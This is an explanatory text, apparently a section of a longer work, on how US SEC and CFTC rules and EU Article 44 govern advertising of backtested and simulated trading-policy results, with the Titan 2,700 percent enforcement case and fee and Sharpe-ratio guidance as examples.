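The firm whose learned policy reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 in a backtest may want to show that figure to clients as well as to its approval committee. The rules for doing so depend on where the firm does business and what it sells. In the US, the SEC restricts who may see an investment adviser's simulated results, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, requires a warning next to simulated results. The EU requires simulations to be based on real past performance.

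### What counts as hypothetical performance

The SEC's Marketing Rule (Rule 206(4)-1) has bound all registered investment advisers since November 2022. It treats results as hypothetical performance if no real portfolio of the adviser produced them. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the release adopting the rule, explains how this applies to different kinds of result.

| Result a firm might show | Hypothetical? |
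|---|---|
| Backtest on last year's prices | Yes |
| Result from a simulated market such as ABIDES | Yes |
| Paper trading | Yes |
| Target or forecast for future returns | Yes |
| Live trading with a substantial amount of the firm's own money | No |
| Live trading with a token amount of the firm's own money | Probably |
| Return of an index, shown as a benchmark | No, unless the adviser presents it as achievable |

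Some advisers objected to including model portfolios that they manage in real time, since nobody can choose those trades with hindsight. The SEC included them because an adviser with no money at risk may trade differently. The experiment with 32 trading methods somewhat supports this view, as Qwen's alpha was positive in paper trading but negative with real money.

A firm can't avoid the "hypothetical performance" label by putting only $1,000 into a strategy. It must either invest enough to show that it isn't evading the SEC's rule or be able to show that it reasonably intends to offer the strategy to investors. The SEC doesn't specify a minimum investment.

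Retraining complicates the distinction between real and simulated performance. If a firm refits its policy every week, the account's live record for the year is real performance, even though 52 versions of the policy produced it. If the firm instead runs December's version on the whole year's data and reports that return, it is showing a backtest, because that version did not exist for most of the year.

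The rule covers advertisements, which normally means communications to more than one person. The Investment Adviser Association's *Marketing Rule Outline* (2023) notes that a single recipient is enough if the communication contains hypothetical performance. There are exceptions for answers to unsolicited requests, one-on-one communications with investors in private funds, and unscripted live conversations. The rule binds only investment advisers, so it did not apply when Nasdaq, an exchange, advertised the simulated gains of its order timer.

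### The three conditions

An adviser may advertise hypothetical performance if it does three things:

1. It adopts and follows policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and investment goals of the intended audience.
2. It gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation.
3. It gives the audience enough information to understand the risks and limitations of relying on the results. For investors in private funds, an offer to provide this promptly is enough.

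The first condition makes it hard to show simulated results to the general public. An adviser who puts a backtest on a public website cannot know who will read it, and so cannot judge whether it is relevant to them. The SEC therefore believes that advisers generally cannot use hypothetical performance in advertising aimed at a mass audience. It wants such results to go only to investors with the expertise and resources to analyse them.

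An adviser can define its audience by experience, net worth or legal categories of wealthy investor. Wealth is a rough substitute for expertise, since someone who made $10 million selling a chain of restaurants may know nothing about backtest overfitting. The SEC lets advisers rely on such categories because testing each reader would be impractical, but simulated results probably still reach many people who can't evaluate them.

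The other two conditions apply directly to a policy trained in simulation. The SEC notes that computers let an adviser backtest thousands of model portfolios and advertise only the best. It expects advisers to give clients risk information, for example that they produced dozens of other results under different assumptions. The firm with the ratio of 3.0 should therefore tell clients about its 100 versions, but the conditions do not require it to calculate how much of the 3.0 is due to luck.

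The adviser should also disclose any known reasons why real results might differ. If the developers know that the simulation ignores market impact because the simulated traders never respond to the policy's orders, the advertisement should include that. The adviser can keep trade secrets such as its network's weights private, because it needs to describe its method only in general terms and does not have to let readers reproduce the result.

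Meeting the conditions does not excuse a misleading advertisement. In the 32-method experiment, DeepSeek's 2025 backtest used 10× leverage, while its paper account used 2×. An adviser who advertised the backtest result with a description of the paper account's system would probably be making an untrue statement, because the result would depend on materially different assumptions from those stated.

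### Titan's 2,700 percent

Titan Global Capital Management, a New York adviser, sold investment strategies to the public through a mobile app, where a customer could open an account with $100. On 21 August 2023 it became the first firm the SEC charged under the amended rule. Titan had chosen to follow the rule early, in June 2021, two months before it launched a cryptocurrency strategy.

Titan advertised an annualised return of 2,700 percent for that strategy. According to the SEC's order, quoted in *5 Takeaways From SEC's First Marketing Rule Action* (Kanter, Monaco and Cruz, 2023), the figure was based on a hypothetical account in which nobody had traded. The account's calculated return from 10 to 31 August 2021 was 21 percent, and Titan assumed that the strategy would earn the same in every three-week period for a year.

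The annual figure follows from compounding. There are about 17.4 three-week periods in a year, so the growth factor is:

1.21^17.4 ≈ 27.5

That is a gain of about 2,650 percent, and rounding in the 21 percent would account for the rest. At that rate, an account of $10,000 would grow to about $275,000 after one year and $7.5 million after two. The method also magnifies small differences, since a three-week gain of 10 percent would have become an annual return of about 420 percent.

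If a cryptocurrency portfolio has an annual volatility of 70 percent, chance alone typically moves it by about 17 percent in three weeks, so a gain of 21 percent over that period is weak evidence that the strategy works.

Titan's advertisements did not disclose that the projected 2,700 percent return was based on a hypothetical account, that the account had gained 21 percent in three weeks, or that the projection assumed this would continue all year. They also omitted how likely Titan thought that was and whether the figure allowed for fees. Some information was available behind links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record", including a statement that the calculation used short-term results. The SEC found this inadequate because it was less clear and prominent than the projection. Kanter and colleagues conclude that putting the required disclosures behind links is risky.

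Longer disclosures might not have made the advertisement compliant. Titan had not adopted the policies that the first condition requires, and its customers were mostly members of the public, the audience for which advertising hypothetical performance is hardest to justify.

Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2023). It paid $192,454 in disgorgement (the return of improper gains), $7,598 in interest and an $850,000 penalty, or $1,050,052 in total. The settlement also covered unrelated failings, such as employees applying clients' signatures to documents, so the total wasn't for the misleading number alone. The SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025) records that 19,164 investors received compensation, an average of about $54 each.

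### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

SEC staff have since answered several questions about the rule, though their answers have no legal force. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026) contains the answers most relevant to trading policies.

Under SEC staff guidance from March 2025, an adviser may show a measure such as the Sharpe ratio calculated before fees if it labels the measure clearly and shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently, over a period that includes the one used for the measure. Fees can change the Sharpe ratio a lot. A portfolio that returns 10 percent with 12 percent volatility when cash pays 4 percent has a ratio of 0.5 before fees and about 0.38 after a 1.5 percent fee.

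The staff declined to decide whether a Sharpe ratio counts as "performance". An adviser might therefore argue that a simulated ratio of 3.0, shown without returns, is not hypothetical performance and need not meet the three conditions. That would be a bold reading, because the only reason to show the ratio is to indicate how well the strategy performs. The rule's general ban on misleading advertisements would apply either way.

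In January 2026 the staff relaxed their position on fees. Advisers no longer always have to recalculate past returns with the higher fee when new clients will pay more than past ones did. Whether returns based on the lower fee are misleading depends on the circumstances, including what the adviser discloses. The change could matter after a live pilot with the firm's own money, which is usually not charged a management fee. All three conditions still apply under both sets of answers.

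The SEC's examiners have recently concentrated on parts of the Marketing Rule other than hypothetical performance. Mayer Brown's *SEC Exam Staff’s Latest Risk Alert Regarding Compliance with the Advisers Act* (2025) describes a December 2025 alert about testimonials, endorsements and ratings. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule*, commenting on that alert, reports only one enforcement action under the rule since the change of administration. Most actions so far have involved hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. The conditions on advertising hypothetical performance remain in force, but advisers seem less likely to be penalized for breaking them than in 2023.

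### Claims about the method

An adviser can also mislead clients without citing any figures. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to choose investments by applying machine learning to its clients' data, but the SEC found that it lacked that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

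A claim about the method is usually easier to check than a claim about returns. If a firm says "We train our policy by reinforcement learning in a market simulator", an examiner can check the code and training records as soon as the claim is published. Whether "Our policy will save you 2 basis points per order" proves true depends on the simulator, the assumptions and what markets do next. Titan's arithmetic was roughly right, but the advertisement was misleading because readers did not know the assumptions behind the calculation.

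A true claim about a trading method can also imply something about returns. "Our AI has practised on ten million simulated trades" may be accurate, but many readers will infer that the AI trades well. The SEC considers it misleading for an adviser to present hypothetical performance and the potential benefits of its methods without a fair account of the risks. A reviewer could ask the firm to add that the policy has never traded with real money.

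### The futures warning

CFTC Rule 4.41 covers advertising by commodity pool operators, who run funds that trade futures, and commodity trading advisors, who give advice on trading them. The CFTC originally proposed to ban simulated results from their advertising, but after public comments it allowed them with a prescribed warning.

The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 4.41* forbids anyone to present simulated trading results without a required statement. In the standard wording, the firm warns that no real trades took place, that the results may over- or undercompensate for factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that the program's designers had the benefit of hindsight. The firm also states that it does not claim any account is likely to achieve similar profits or losses.

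The warning must be prominent, and the CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) clarified that it must appear immediately next to the simulated results. A 2001 CFTC staff letter lists the communications the rule covers, from letters and circulars to seminars and television. Titan's links would probably not have satisfied this rule either.

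The CFTC's standard warning rightly mentions missing liquidity and hindsight, two of the main reasons backtests overstate profits. But every firm prints the same text, so readers get identical warnings about a single policy tested in a carefully calibrated simulator and the best of 1,000 policies tested in a crude replay. Unlike the SEC, the CFTC allows firms to advertise simulated results to the general public with this warning, so the readers least able to judge the results get only the standard text.

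### The EU conditions

Article 44 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) applies to everything an investment firm tells its retail and professional clients, including potential ones. The firm may show simulated past performance only if it meets these conditions:

- The information relates to a financial instrument or a financial index.
- The simulation rests on the actual past performance of instruments or indices that are the same as the one on offer, substantially the same, or underlie it.
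- That actual performance covers the preceding five years, or the instrument's whole life if shorter, in complete 12-month periods.
- The simulated results carry a prominent warning that they are simulated and that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future.

The firm must also state the period and source of the data, disclose the effect of fees if the results exclude them, and avoid making past performance the most prominent feature. In the UK, the condition about actual past performance is now in an FCA handbook rule dated 23 October 2025.

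The first condition appears to exclude investment services. Article 44 allows firms to show a service's actual past performance, but its paragraph on simulated performance mentions only instruments and indices. Read literally, a firm could show a backtest for a fund or a structured note, but not for a service such as managing a client's account. The Amsterdam broker that sells shares for clients probably could not advertise its policy's simulated savings as past performance, unless it persuaded the regulator that trading costs are not performance.

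The five-year requirement prevents the kind of extrapolation Titan used, but it can make a learned policy look better than it is. If a firm divided its data by year as Yu and colleagues did and published a five-year simulation, it would include four years already used to develop the policy, and the results would probably be best in those years. Article 44 does not require firms to separate training years from test years. A careful firm would label both in the chart, because the general duty not to obscure important information also applies.

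### Could a synthetic market qualify?

A replay of recorded prices probably meets the condition on actual past performance if the product consists of the shares whose prices the firm replays, because those prices are real. However, the policy's own orders might have changed the prices if it had been trading at the time.

Results from an agent-based market are much harder to defend. ABIDES steers its simulated prices with historical data, and other simulators adjust their traders until the results resemble recorded trading. The policy still trades against prices that never occurred, although a firm could argue that its results are "based on" actual performance because the developers used real prices to build the market. The other conditions also depend on a dated record, because the actual performance has to cover complete 12-month periods. The simulator fitted to a single day of Hang Seng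 futures clearly fails that test. Noble and colleagues used two years of data, which is still too short for shares that have traded for longer.

On the most natural reading, therefore, results from a synthetic market do not qualify as simulated past performance that a firm may show to clients. Results from a market of randomly trading agents with no link to real prices would not qualify on any reading.

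A firm might try to present the result as a forecast instead. Article 44 forbids forecasts based on simulated past performance, but a result from a synthetic market arguably isn't *past* performance. The firm would still need reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and scenarios for both good and bad markets. The assumption about market impact would be the hardest to support for a policy that trades in large size. The neural simulators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested made impact grow too quickly with order size, so a forecast from one of them would rest on an assumption that the evidence contradicts. A regulator might also reject the argument that synthetic results aren't past performance, since accepting it would allow weaker evidence in a forecast than in a description of the past.

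### Whom the rules protect

| | SEC Marketing Rule | CFTC Rule 4.41 | EU Article 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Registered investment advisers | Mainly futures funds' operators and futures advisers | Investment firms |
| Main protection | A suitable audience that receives the assumptions and risks | A fixed warning | Real past data and a warning |
| Backtest shown to the general public | Generally not allowed | Allowed with the warning | Allowed for instruments and indices, if it meets the conditions |
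| Result from a synthetic market | Allowed for a suitable audience | Allowed with the warning | Probably not allowed as past performance |

All three protect people who are deciding whether to trust a firm with their money. They need protection because they can't inspect the simulator and may overestimate their ability to judge it. The SEC cites a 2016 FINRA survey in which 56 percent of respondents answered fewer than half of the financial knowledge questions correctly, while 65 percent rated their investing knowledge as high.

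These three rules do not protect an internal approval committee. The developers can write that their policy "achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 in testing" and leave out the other 99 versions without breaking any of the rules, as long as the document stays inside the firm. A wealthy client who receives the same claim in an advertisement is entitled to the assumptions and the known limitations.

Other rules affect the committee's evidence less directly. RTS 6 requires European firms to test their algorithms, and the PRA expects banks' test documents to record material differences between the test and live environments. The PRA's expectation is closest to the advertising rules, but a bank could meet it by listing hardware differences without disclosing how many versions its developers tried. The SEC has also sued a former Two Sigma modeller for allegedly deceiving the firm on purpose. An adviser,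 however, can break the Marketing Rule without intending to deceive anyone, by having no policy on who sees its backtests.

A firm can fill much of this gap itself by giving its committee at least the information that the SEC would require it to give a client. The model disclosure in the previous section goes further by including the deflated Sharpe ratio. This takes little extra work, since advisers must already keep the documents that support performance figures in their advertisements, which may include the developers' version log.

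A salesperson who sends the committee's two-page internal summary to even one prospective client to win their business can also turn it into an advertisement containing hypothetical performance, which must meet all three conditions. The conditions would not apply if the client had asked for the summary without prompting, but the general ban on misleading clients still would.
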